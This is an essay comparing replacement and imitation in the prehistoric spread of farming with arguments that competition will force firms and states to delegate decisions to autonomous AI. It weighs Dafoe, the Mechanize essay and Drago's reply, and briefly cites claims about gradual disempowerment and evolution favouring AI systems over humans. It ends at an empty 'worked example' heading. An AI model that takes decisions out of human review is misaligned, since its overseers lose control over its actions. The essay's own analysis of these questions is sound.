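# Replacement or imitation in the spread of farming, and what it implies for AI adoption

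## How farming spread, and what replacement and imitation mean

In the spread of farming, also called the Neolithic transition, growing crops and keeping animals took the place of hunting, gathering and fishing over most of the habitable world. All humans were foragers, or hunter-gatherers, for more than 95 percent of our species' history. Cultivation began about 12,000 years ago. Farming then spread from a few homelands to regions where other people already lived. Archaeologists and geneticists have argued for more than half a century about whether the farmers' descendants replaced those people, whether those people learned to farm themselves, or whether some of each happened.

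### Homelands and dates

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) lists at least 11 regions, on most continents, where people domesticated plants or animals independently. Most of them began either between about 12,000 and 9,000 years ago or between about 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. The total depends on how strictly one defines "independently", because a group may domesticate a local plant after seeing its neighbours domesticate another. A December 2025 map by the archaeologist Robert Spengler, *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication*, shows twice as many for plants alone. Wheat, barley and rice took some 2,000 to 4,000 years of cultivation to lose the wild trait of shedding their ripe seed. Domestication happened in settings as different as tropical forest, desert and high mountains, so Gillis, Dal Corso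 and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, doubt that any single cause explains it.

The farming at the centre of the dispute began in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the southern Levant through northern Syria and southeastern Turkey to the Zagros Mountains of Iran. *The Origins of Agriculture in the Near East* (Zeder 2011) reported that people there domesticated plants and animals at roughly the same time; archaeologists had once thought that animals came at least 1,500 years later. Different communities added different species over several thousand years, eventually producing a common set that archaeologists call the Neolithic package: wheat, barley, lentils, peas, chickpeas, sheep, goats, pigs and cattle. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort 2025) dates this set to about 9,000 years ago. The gap between the first farming and the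 complete package matters for dating the spread, because simulations that start from the oldest farming layers at Jericho, nearly 12,000 years old, bring farming to Europe about 2,000 years too early.

Farming entered Europe from western Anatolia (the Asian part of modern Turkey) and the Aegean around 8,600 years ago, according to Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025, *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*). It may have reached Crete a little earlier, since the genomes in *Ancient DNA reveals admixture history and endogamy in the prehistoric Aegean* (2023) are consistent with a small group of Anatolian farmers settling there early in the seventh millennium BCE. From the Aegean, farming spread inland along the Danube, the Rhine and other river valleys, and along the Mediterranean coast to Iberia. The inland farmers settled the fertile loess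 soils of the southern Netherlands and Belgium (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026, *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*). Farther north the advance stalled, and Denmark's foragers carried on for more than a thousand years after their neighbours in central Europe had given way to farmers (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024, *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*). A companion study, *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024), places the large shift from forager to Anatolian farmer ancestry west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic, where the new ancestry appears in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and in Denmark about 5,900 years ago.

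| Region | Farming arrives, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Balkans | 6700 BCE | *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* |
| Western Mediterranean coast | 5900–5400 BCE | Fort |
| Southern Netherlands | 5500 BCE | Olalde and colleagues |
| Denmark | 3900 BCE | Allentoft and colleagues |
| Iran to the Indus Valley | 6000–3000 BCE | Fort |
| East Asia (rice) | 5000 BCE–950 CE | Fort |
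| Eastern Africa (Bantu expansion) | 1400 BCE–550 CE | Fort |
| Japan (rice) | 850 BCE–1050 CE | Fort |

Europe and Anatolia have far more radiocarbon dates than any other part of the world, and most of the debate about replacement has been about these two regions.

### What the dates and the DNA measure

A radiocarbon date gives the time since a plant or animal died. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air or their food. After death they take in no more, and the amount left halves about every 5,700 years. A laboratory measures what remains and calculates an age in radiocarbon years. Because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, researchers then calibrate that age, converting it to a calendar date with a curve built from tree rings and other material of known age. In *Vittrup Man*, Fischer, Sjögren and colleagues (2024) dated a skeleton from a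 Danish bog. Its bones gave a combined age of 4,513 radiocarbon years, give or take 19. The team subtracted 33 years because the man had eaten some seafood, and carbon from the sea makes bones look too old. Counting back from 1950, the reference year for radiocarbon ages, would put his death near 2530 BCE, but calibration puts it between 3345 and 3029 BCE. Dating a charred grain of wheat in the same way shows that someone had wheat at that place by that time, but does not reveal the grower's ancestry.

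Ancient DNA shows whom people descended from. Researchers drill powder from teeth or dense bone, read the fragments of DNA that survive, and compare them at points in the genome where people differ. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2019) examined bones in which less than 2 percent of the DNA was human, so the team targeted 1.24 million chosen points and recovered between 129,000 and 917,000 of them per person. It then looked for the mixture of other populations that best reproduced the result. Early farmers at Boncuklu, a village in central Anatolia, fitted a mixture of about 90 percent from a population related to a forager who had lived in the region about five thousand years earlier, and 10 percent from one related to early farmers in Iran. These fractions, called ancestry shares, don't directly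 show how anybody lived, as *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) stresses. Geneticists' labels can mislead because "early farmer" and "hunter-gatherer" are names for lines of descent, and a person of early farmer descent may have fished for a living. To learn about livelihoods, researchers rely on tools, seeds, animal bones and the chemistry of the skeleton, where carbon and nitrogen reflect diet and strontium reflects where someone grew up.

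### Movement and learning

Farming spreads by demic diffusion when farmers move into new land and have more surviving children, and by cultural diffusion when people outside the original group learn it. Demic diffusion requires only vertical transmission, in which children learn to farm from their parents. Cultural diffusion relies on horizontal transmission, in which foragers learn from the farmers around them. LaPolice and colleagues include learning "either by choice or by force", so a forager who learns to farm because farmers compel them to work a field has also learned horizontally. Most current models combine demic and cultural diffusion.

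Replacement means that newcomers' descendants make up most of a region's later population. Imitation means that people take up a practice from others, whether because it attracts them or because they are under pressure.

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe introduced the idea of a "Neolithic Revolution" in the first half of the twentieth century. Radiocarbon dating later made the Neolithic in most regions 1,000 to 3,000 years older than earlier methods had, and Childe wrote in 1957 that it had "indeed vindicated the Orient's priority over Europe in farming". In 1965 Grahame Clark sorted 86 of the earliest farming sites into three periods and drew the first map that clearly showed farming spreading gradually out of the Near East. Such a map shows the direction and order of the spread, but not whether people moved or only their ideas did.

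In 1961, Munro Edmonson tried to measure how fast farming spread, assuming that it spread as an idea. In *Measuring the Rate of Spread of Early Farming in Europe*, Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza (1971) objected to both his method and this assumption. The second objection is the one that lasted, because a rate of spread does not identify its cause. Using 53 dated sites, they estimated a rate of about one kilometre per year.

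Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza was a geneticist who had first worked on bacteria. Fort (2022) recounts in *Prehistoric spread rates and genetic clines* that in the early 1960s he took blood samples in Apulia and Sardinia, two regions with similar megalithic monuments, hoping to find a shared population behind them. He found no genetic similarity and concluded that only very large movements of people would leave a genetic trace. Farmers looked like the best candidates because they live much more densely than foragers. In 1970 he met the archaeologist Albert Ammerman, who had been collecting early Neolithic dates, and within about a year they had measured how fast farming spread and had an explanation for it. Cavalli-Sforza coined the term "demic diffusion", from the Greek *demos*, people.

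The proposal was radical, because many archaeologists then believed that foragers had learned farming from their neighbours. Cavalli-Sforza had several reasons for it. When he put growth and migration rates from recent peoples into a formula for how fast a growing population spreads, the result was close to the speed at which farming had spread. The frequency of some genes in modern Europeans changed with distance from the Near East. In fieldwork in Italy, Ammerman had found a break in stone tools between the last foragers and the first farmers, and almost no forager remains at open-air farming settlements. Cavalli-Sforza had also watched African foragers resist becoming farmers, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because he could observe only those who had not already switched. Both men expected that some foragers had taken up farming through marriage or learning. Fort lists the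 belief that they attributed the spread to farmers alone among the persistent misunderstandings of their work.

### Who farmed, and who had a choice

The dispute of 1971 was about whether newcomers or locals farmed afterwards. The answer does not settle whether the locals had a tolerable alternative, meaning a way to live without farming that would have left them about as well fed, as safe and as able to raise children as before. The two questions are easy to confuse because "replacement" sounds like conquest and "imitation" sounds like free choice.

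| | Locals had a tolerable alternative | Locals had none |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomers farmed** | Farmers settle apparently empty uplands in the northeastern Netherlands | Farmers take over Denmark (probable) |
| **Locals farmed** | Dutch wetland communities add some crops and animals | Dragsholm Man adopts the newcomers' way of life (possible) |

Both cases in the left-hand column come from the same part of Europe. Around 3500 BCE, farmers of the Funnelbeaker culture settled a sandy plateau in the northeastern Netherlands where, Olalde and colleagues note, archaeologists have found no earlier graves or settlements. Elsewhere in the country, people in the river deltas and on the coasts still lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, with some farming on the side. They continued to do so until about 3000 BCE, so their alternative was evidently tolerable. It is a little less certain that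 the plateau was empty, because bone survives badly in those soils and foragers may have hunted there from camps elsewhere.

In Denmark, only half of the classification is secure. Allentoft and colleagues studied 100 skeletons and found that ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly around 3900 BCE, with little genetic contribution from the local foragers, the Ertebølle people. This shows that newcomers did the farming. The other half, that the Ertebølle people had no tolerable alternative, is inferred from their disappearance within decades or perhaps centuries, after they had lasted for thousands of years. Allentoft and colleagues do not know how they disappeared. The inference also has a gap, because chemical traces in their bones show that seafood had become their main source of protein, and farming would not have depleted the fish and shellfish. The food may still have been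 there, and the Ertebølle people may instead have lost access to the shore, become unsafe, or died of disease.

Dragsholm Man lived through that change, sometime between about 4000 and 3700 BCE. He had local forager ancestry, but he was buried with Funnelbeaker goods and ate a farmer's diet, so he belongs among the locals who farmed. Nobody can tell from his bones whether he farmed willingly. The only evidence that he was pressured into it is that his own people were disappearing around him.

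Replacement need not be violent. LaPolice and colleagues begin their simplest model with foragers living at one-twentieth of the farmers' density. Suppose that farmers fill a region without harming anyone, and that every forager then takes up farming and marries in. Forager descent would make up one part in 21 of the population's ancestry, or just under 5 percent. With the fivefold difference in effective population size that Tsoupas and colleagues estimate for the inland route, it would be one part in six, or about 17 percent. In both cases the adoption share, the fraction of foragers who took up farming, is 100 percent, yet a geneticist would report that newcomers had largely replaced the locals. Foragers who join earlier, while there is still land to fill, multiply along with the farmers and leave more descendants.

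Imitation need not be voluntary. When farmers clear woodland, game becomes scarce, and a forager family may plant barley because its hunting ground has gone. Pollen from Lake Højby in eastern Denmark shows that farmers began cutting into the old forest as soon as they arrived, and within about 250 years the land around the lake was mostly open grass. A forager family that turned to crops at that point would count as imitators in any model of the spread. The models' learning rate, which is how often contact with farmers turns a forager into a farmer, would include both this family and one that took up farming because it preferred bread.

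### Hard cases

A single case can fit more than one of these definitions. Suppose a farmer woman joins a forager band, as seems to have happened repeatedly in the Dutch wetlands. There, all 43 of the Early and Middle Neolithic men whom Olalde and colleagues could classify had male-line ancestry common among earlier foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lines came from farmers. The woman's move looks demic, but the band's learning from her is cultural diffusion. The band remains the same community on the same land, so on the question of who farmed, it counts as local, even though each child she has shifts its ancestry towards the newcomers. Whether she had an alternative is a separate question from whether the band did. She may have come as a bride or as a captive, and the genetic pattern would be the same.

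Children with one farming and one foraging parent are also hard to classify. A child who grows up on the farm learns farming from a parent, which is vertical transmission, but half of the child's ancestry is forager. If the forager parent never farmed, forager ancestry has entered the farming population without any adult changing livelihood. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza count interbreeding, along with learning, as cultural diffusion, so anyone comparing estimates of the "cultural" part of the spread has to check whether they include intermarriage. The classification also depends on where these children grew up. From the limited DNA available from Scandinavia, Fischer and colleagues judge that such children were common among fisher-hunters and uncommon among farmers.

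Vittrup Man, the skeleton from the dating example, may have been a captive. He grew up on a northern coast, probably in Norway or Sweden, and ate like a forager until his late teens. He then lived in Denmark and ate like a farmer until someone killed him in his thirties with at least eight blows to the head. His genome shows no recent farmer ancestry. Fischer and colleagues suggest that he either came with the trade in flint axes and settled as an equal, or was a prisoner whom the farmers kept for his labour. His remains are consistent with both accounts, so his imitation of the farmers could have been by choice or by force. In his case the forager was the newcomer and the farmers were the locals, so "newcomer" has to mean the population that brought farming into a region, regardless of who arrived last.

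Some foragers also kept livestock. *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic crop package to South Asia* (2022) leaves Bagor, in India, out of a list of South Asian sites as "Mesolithic with domesticated animals", meaning a forager site with livestock. Gillis and colleagues warn that dividing people into foragers and farmers overlooks everyone in between. Some threshold is still unavoidable, and the usual one, which LaPolice and colleagues apply, is that a farmer is someone who mainly farms. By that rule, people who mainly forage but keep a few pigs are still foragers, though they have imitated one item of the package. A lower threshold would count them as adopters, which could raise a whole region's adoption share even if nobody's diet had changed.

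These distinctions matter for AI because some writers argue that competition will leave firms and states no real choice but delegation, meaning that they let AI systems make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. If farming spread because farming populations grew faster than others, it is a precedent for what happens to groups that don't adopt a new technology. If foragers took up farming themselves, its relevance to AI depends on whether they could have declined.

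## The argument that competition will make delegating to AI compulsory

The argument for compulsory delegation has three premises, in which a "group" can be a firm, an army or a state:

1. Groups that delegate to autonomous AI gain an advantage over groups that keep people deciding.
2. This advantage takes resources, such as customers or territory, away from the other groups.
3. Groups that hold out can neither shield themselves from the loss nor agree with their rivals that everyone will hold out.

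If all three are true, the groups that survive will be groups that delegate, whatever their members want.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose one bank lets AI agents approve loans, and so lends faster and more cheaply than a rival whose staff approve each loan. If the first bank grows by lending to people who couldn't get a loan before, the rival has lost nothing and premise 2 is false. If borrowers leave the rival, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 may still be false. The rival may have loyal customers in a region where the first bank has no licence, or the law may require a person to sign every loan at both banks.

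The argument's premises fit the spread of farming with little change. Farmers get more food from a square kilometre than foragers do, they take land that foragers use, and the foragers can neither keep them out nor persuade them to stop. The spread of farming therefore offers evidence of how such contests end, although the outcome was very different for foragers in Denmark and in the Dutch wetlands.

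### Using AI and delegating to it

A doctor who asks an AI system for possible diagnoses and then chooses among them is using AI, whereas a hospital that lets the system order tests and prescribe drugs without a doctor approving each order has delegated to it. Premise 1 compares the delegating hospital with one where doctors decide, and those doctors may also use AI heavily. Evidence that hospitals with AI outperform hospitals without it therefore does not show whether the premise is true. Supporting it would require evidence of a further gain from taking the doctor out of the decision.

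One possible gain from delegating is speed. In a February 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin described a military standoff in which each side must keep choosing whether to escalate or back down. People might take days or weeks to make these choices, while AI-run forces could make them all in minutes. His guest was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe answered that the right degree of autonomy depends on the stakes, the resources involved and what the system can physically do, and that human review matters much more when an AI system controls weapons. But he also mentioned the worry of Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, that time pressure could lead to a "flash escalation". That pressure makes human review hardest to keep in military use, where it is also most important.

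Speed can also hurt the groups that have it. Dafoe recalled the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms set off a sell-off that wiped out trillions of dollars on paper before emergency measures stopped it. Stock markets halt trading after a sudden movement and have rules for reversing the trades. Because these rules bind every trader, no firm falls behind its rivals by obeying them. Premise 3 is therefore false in that market, at least for this limit on algorithms. But the limit works there because an exchange can enforce it, and armies have no equivalent enforcer.

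Firms can use AI a little, delegate everything to it, or fall anywhere in between, as people did between foraging and farming. A survey of how many firms "use AI" would be a poor measure of how much they delegate, just as a count of everyone who kept a few crops or pigs would be a poor measure of how much people relied on farming.

### Dafoe's theory of selection

The theory behind the premises comes from Dafoe's 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term for views they reject, but Dafoe thought some of the claims were sound and needed a mechanism.

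Dafoe starts with the puzzle that people make every decision about technology, yet some long trends hardly seem to respond to what anyone decides. He told 80,000 Hours that Germany and Japan were back on their prewar economic paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War, and that the density of transistors on a chip has risen so steadily that people can predict it years ahead. If all such trends were welcome, human effort could explain them.

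He gave farming as an example of an unwelcome trend. He said the evidence suggests that the agricultural revolution "was not great for a lot of people." The health and welfare of the median human probably fell over the long period between it and the Industrial Revolution, he said, and it led to inequality and warfare. He concluded that history is not just the sum of what people try to do.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open how farming spread. If farmers had more surviving children than foragers, average welfare could fall without any forager having to take up farming. If foragers turned to crops because farmers had cleared their hunting grounds, then competition did force them. People may also have taken up farming for good reasons and been unable to foresee where it would lead, in which case competition isn't needed to explain the bad outcome. Dafoe himself mentions the political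 theorist Langdon Winner's idea that societies drift on a "sea of unintended consequences".

Dafoe's own explanation is selection in layers. What two people build this afternoon depends on their ideas and psychology, which are the innermost layer, and on the culture around them. To make their way of living last and spread, they need resources, so they face economic competition. Over a longer period they also face war, because even a people that enjoyed centuries of peace eventually met a hostile neighbour. Dafoe puts the environment outside military and economic competition, since a society can defeat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. The outer layers limit what can survive in the inner ones. He calls the part of the theory about armies and economies "military–economic adaptationism".

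Many groups can ignore a new technology at first. Once one group gains an advantage by using it, pressure from that group eventually reaches all the others, and they must either adopt the technology or lose their resources to the group that has it. Historians who opposed determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

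Dafoe's two outcomes roughly correspond to imitation and replacement. A group that adopts a practice under pressure has imitated its rival, and a group that loses its resources to a rival is on the way to being replaced. But these outcomes leave out people who imitate a practice because they like it, and a group that loses much of its land may live on in what remains.

Dafoe's theory is compatible with both replacement and imitation, since both end with farmers nearly everywhere. Groups that refused to farm and still kept their resources would be a bigger problem for it. The Dutch wetland communities come close to this, since they remained mainly foragers for some 2,500 years after farmers had settled the loess soils to the south. Their way of life did end, so they are consistent with the theory's "eventually". But a theory with no time limit can accommodate any delay, and people deciding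 about AI now would learn most of what they want to know from whether the delay will be even fifty years.

Dafoe's own cases are mostly of groups that adopted the new technology. Citing the historian Thomas Hughes, he says Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its idea of democracy, until the extra cost became excessive and it moved to a national grid. He considers Tokugawa Japan the cleanest case. It gave up firearms for roughly two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853. Groups may also foresee a loss and change before a rival has harmed them, which Dafoe calls vicarious selection.

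Wiblin questioned how strong competitive pressure is today. Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, he objected, so the risk of a French invasion has little effect on how it plans its cities or housing. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but thought that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politics in almost every country.

There is statistical evidence that the pressure varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) examined how states adopted new technologies over the past two hundred years. States adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and competition was therefore stronger. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote new technology coincided with concern about foreign rivals. This supports Dafoe on imitation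 under pressure, but it is weaker support for compulsion. A state that adopts a technology sooner because of its rivals might have adopted it anyway, and the study is about adoption, which is closer to using AI than to delegating to it.

The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian selection quite likely applies to societies in some form, but he denies that social scientists must therefore change their practices substantially. If he is right, calling the spread of farming "selection" does not replace the ordinary historical work of finding out who put pressure on whom, and how.

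### The constructivist objection

Many sociologists and historians of technology would reject the argument at the start. These social constructivists study how particular people came to design and adopt technologies, and they find dead ends, rival visions and accidents where determinists see a single path. Early makers of the bicycle, for example, had several competing ideas of what it should be. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers chose, not because electricity was bound to win.

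The objection is partly political. Scholars have long recognised that determinism has an antidemocratic slant (Dotson 2015), and some now ask how people come to believe that a technology is obligatory. If citizens hear that autonomous AI is coming whatever they do, they have less reason to argue about whether they want it.

Dafoe answers that both views can be right because they apply at different scales. He observes that scholars who study daily life closely are more likely to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, and that scholars' conclusions become more deterministic as the periods they study get longer. War, for example, is rare in any one person's life but common over centuries, so a close study of a few years will usually miss it. He compares the determinist to someone who notices that the sea rises and falls with the position of the moon. Experts on wind and on thrown stones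 would be wrong to dismiss this pattern merely because nobody had yet explained how the moon could pull on water. He adds that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, or they will waste their effort.

This explains well why the two camps disagree, but it is less helpful for AI. Farming spread over thousands of years, and Dafoe expects competition to dominate on that timescale. Within years, a few companies and governments may decide how much to delegate to AI, and Dafoe says that ideas and personalities matter more over such short periods.

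Dafoe also concedes that, because groups act on threats they have only imagined, an observer can "equally say" that an ideology of capitalism or of military greatness explains their behavior. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that merely believing AI will transform society creates pressure to be first. If enough leaders believe premise 1, they may all delegate even if it is false, so an observer would see the same race either way. One way to test the premise would be to check whether the groups that delegated first did better.

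### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much bolder case in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay that ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at the company. They call the choice between building AI tools that assist workers and building agents that replace them "a false choice". They argue that agents will come because they are more useful, and that people can only decide whether to hurry them along. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor.

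They think agents will win because human workers are a bottleneck. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots that need no human help can clean a thousand rooms at once. They extend this to virtually every job, and since managers mostly make decisions, full automation in their sense would include delegating decisions to AI. But the example is about labour. A hotel could have robots clean every room while a person still decided on the budget, the suppliers and what to do about a guest's complaint. For premise 1 to hold, human decisions would have to be a bottleneck too, and how serious a bottleneck depends on how many decisions there are and how quickly someone has to make them.

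Barnett and colleagues also predict that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. This prediction does not apply to a nation that uses AI heavily but keeps people in charge of decisions.

To support the claim that nobody can hold back such a technology, they list several attempts that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases, people wanted the technology and a government tried to keep it from them. The cases are good evidence that people get around bans. But a group compelled to adopt a technology takes it up without wanting it. Nuclear weapons, another of their examples, are closer to compulsion, because a state may build them out of fear alone.

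They do accept that societies can refuse some technologies. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring any competitive advantage, so one generation's restraint is weak evidence. But they argue that nobody can forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Farming would have trouble meeting this condition, since domestication took thousands of years and farming spread across Europe at only about a kilometre a year.

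### Independent invention

The essay's main historical evidence is that people keep inventing the same things separately. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both farmed intensively, with irrigation and terraces. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution and that societies in similar conditions will find it.

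Farming is among the best examples they could have chosen, because its 11 or more separate homelands are strong evidence that it was likely to arise somewhere. If each of *n* isolated regions has a chance *p* of inventing farming during some period, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 regions and a one-in-five chance in each, that comes to almost 99 percent, although any given region will probably not invent it. Estimating *p* from the real record would also require counting the regions where foragers had suitable plants but never farmed them, which a list of homelands leaves out.

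None of this is evidence about whether anyone was forced to farm. That depends on what happened when people who didn't farm met people who did, and independent inventors had not met any farmers. Rivalry with other foragers may have pushed them into growing food, but the same list of homelands would result if they liked having a store of grain, or if a change of climate had made cultivation easier. To find out whether farming was compulsory, we have to look at the places it spread to, where most of the world's farmers got it from someone else. The meeting of 1519 doesn't help either, because both sides already farmed.

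Independent invention matters for one part of premise 3. If several laboratories would build much the same AI system within a year or two of each other, one laboratory's refusal to build it will not stop rivals from getting it. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. So a group that holds out should expect its rivals to have the technology, but this doesn't establish that the group must hand over its own decisions to AI.

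### Drago's reply

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) answered the Mechanize essay section by section three weeks later. Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users, so this is also a dispute between companies with rival products. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born which of them will be saved. Drago thinks the Mechanize essay presents a similar doctrine, and that people find it attractive because it frees them from blame.

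Much of the reply lists things that societies did not invent, did not use or forgot. Mesoamerican children had toys with wheels, but the Aztecs built no carts or wheelbarrows. The Greeks made a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BCE, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century CE. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state. Drago writes that this was because they lacked the kind of competition that produces states and solved their coordination problems in other ways.

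These cases seriously weaken the claim that everyone invents roughly the same things in the same order. They weaken Dafoe's argument much less, because it never depended on that claim. A people can do without carts until a rival with carts arrives, and the remark about states comes close to Dafoe's own view that competition removes the choice. Drago anticipates the reply that the state eventually spread everywhere, and answers that "diffusion is not the same as invention". That is correct, and it weakens the Mechanize essay's evidence, but it doesn't weaken the argument for compulsory delegation, which is about diffusion.

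Drago also complains that the essay's position is unfalsifiable. If a society forgoes a technology, defenders of the position can always say that the advantage was not decisive, or that not enough time has passed. The complaint is fair unless one can measure the advantage separately from the outcome. Researchers can do this roughly for farming, because they can estimate how many people a square kilometre supports under farming and under foraging without knowing who replaced whom. For delegation, one would want a similar measure before the outcome is known, such as how much faster or more cheaply a firm operates when nobody has to approve its AI system's decisions.

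The most constructive part of the reply is a proposal to steer AI development. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years until it became cheap enough to compete with coal. Drago wants the same support for AI that helps people do their work rather than AI that replaces them, but admits that nobody can guarantee this will work. In terms of the argument's premises, this is an attempt to change which groups have the advantage before competition determines which of them prevail. Part of the reply's case rested on how poorly AI agents performed in 2025, and that part has weakened as they have improved.

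One of Drago's proposals is to give each person an AI model, trained on that person's data and loyal to them alone, that would compete, trade information and complete tasks on their behalf. This might keep people in the economy, and a world in which billions of people have their own agents may be better than Mechanize's. But unless owners approved each step, they would still be delegating decisions to AI systems on an enormous scale.

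### Three senses of "compulsory"

People who call delegation compulsory may mean any of three things.

| What happens | Example from farming | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that abstain disappear | Denmark's Ertebølle foragers (probable) | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Groups that abstain give in, because refusing costs too much | A forager family turns to barley after farmers clear its hunting ground | 1, 2 and 3 |
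| No group has to change, but the mix of groups shifts | Farmers settle apparently empty uplands and multiply | 1 only |

Dafoe's phrase "adopt or lose your resources" covers both groups that disappear and groups that give in and adopt. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks relies on a related kind of selection when he argues that evolution will favour AI systems over humans.

An industry's mix of firms can shift heavily toward those that delegate without the others being forced to follow. Suppose that firms that delegate produce a tenth of an industry's output and grow by 10 percent a year, while the rest grow by 2 percent. After about 58 years, the delegating firms will produce nine-tenths of the output, but the other firms will have roughly tripled in size. Those firms lost nothing to the delegating firms and could carry on as before, yet someone who looked only at the industry's totals might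 conclude that human decision-making had been unable to survive.

Barnett and colleagues' claim that a nation without AI would "fall far behind" is about relative position. A country can grow more slowly than its neighbours and remain prosperous and independent. To show that it has no choice but to adopt AI, one must also show that its neighbours will use their lead against it, that its citizens will leave, or that falling behind will harm it in some other way.

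Competition does sometimes make an optional practice compulsory. Farmers who begin on empty land harm nobody, but their grandchildren may need the foragers' land as well. Similarly, once most firms in an industry delegate to AI, suppliers may set deadlines that no human committee can meet, so a firm that was free to abstain at first will find it harder each year. Some writers on gradual disempowerment expect people to lose control through many steps like these, none of which looks like a defeat when it happens.

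The three senses also differ in how far they excuse a firm for delegating. Drago insists that people remain morally responsible for what they do, whatever their incentives. The essay *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency. A firm that would go bankrupt within a year if it kept people making its decisions has at least a partial excuse for delegating them, but a firm that would only grow more slowly can't say it has no choice.

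## What the speed of farming's spread can and cannot show

Whether farming is a precedent for compulsory delegation depends partly on who carried it across Europe. The first measured evidence on this was the speed of its spread, about a kilometre a year. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza argued for demic diffusion partly because this speed matched what they expected of a growing farming population. Later work has confirmed the speed, but the speed supports demic diffusion less firmly than the match suggests.

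### From dated sites to a speed

To measure how fast farming spread, researchers plot the earliest date of farming at each site against its distance from a presumed origin and fit a straight line. If farming generally arrived 1,000 years later at places 1,000 km farther away, the line gives a speed of one kilometre per year. Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza measured the distances of their 53 sites from Jericho, the origin that gave the best fit. The correlation coefficient was 0.89, where 1 would mean that every site lay exactly on the line.

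The estimated speed depends somewhat on how one fits the line. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman repeated the estimate with 735 sites in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (2005). They got 0.71 km a year when they treated all the scatter as error in the distances, and 1.04 when they treated it all as error in the dates. After trying routes around the Mediterranean instead of straight across it, they put the average speed between 0.6 and 1.3 km a year. Their correlations were a little lower than the original 0.89, partly because the 1971 study had left out the Alps and the far north, where farming arrived late.

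An average over 4,000 km can also hide large changes in speed. The archaeologist Jean Guilaine has argued that farming advanced in rapid moves separated by long pauses, and a straight line would fit that history fairly well too.

### Why the front keeps a constant speed

Suppose farmers live in one area surrounded by open land, and in each generation children settle some distance from their parents, in random directions. If the population never grew, the spread would slow as the same number of people thinned out over more land, and getting twice as far would take four times as long. Population growth prevents this slowdown. The few families who settle beyond the edge have plenty of room, so they multiply until they send out as many settlers as the old edge did. Behind them the land fills up and growth stops. The edge always has crowded land behind it and open land ahead, so it moves about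 the same distance in every generation.

The mathematics follows the same picture. At the thin outer edge, the density of farmers falls off exponentially with distance, at some rate *k* per kilometre. If *a* is the growth rate and *D* is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how far people move, growth and movement together push this edge outward at a speed of *a*/*k* + *Dk*. The smallest value this sum can take is at *k* = √(*a*/*D*), and a spreading population soon settles at that minimum, as Fort and Méndez (1999) explain in *Reaction-diffusion waves of advance in the transition to agricultural economics*. The speed of the front is therefore

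*v* = 2√(*aD*).

This is the wave-of-advance model, which Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza borrowed from population biology. The speed rises with the square root of the growth rate, so farmers would need four times the growth rate to advance twice as fast. The speed depends on how fast farmers multiply while land is still plentiful, but not on carrying capacity, the largest population that an area can support.

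### A worked example

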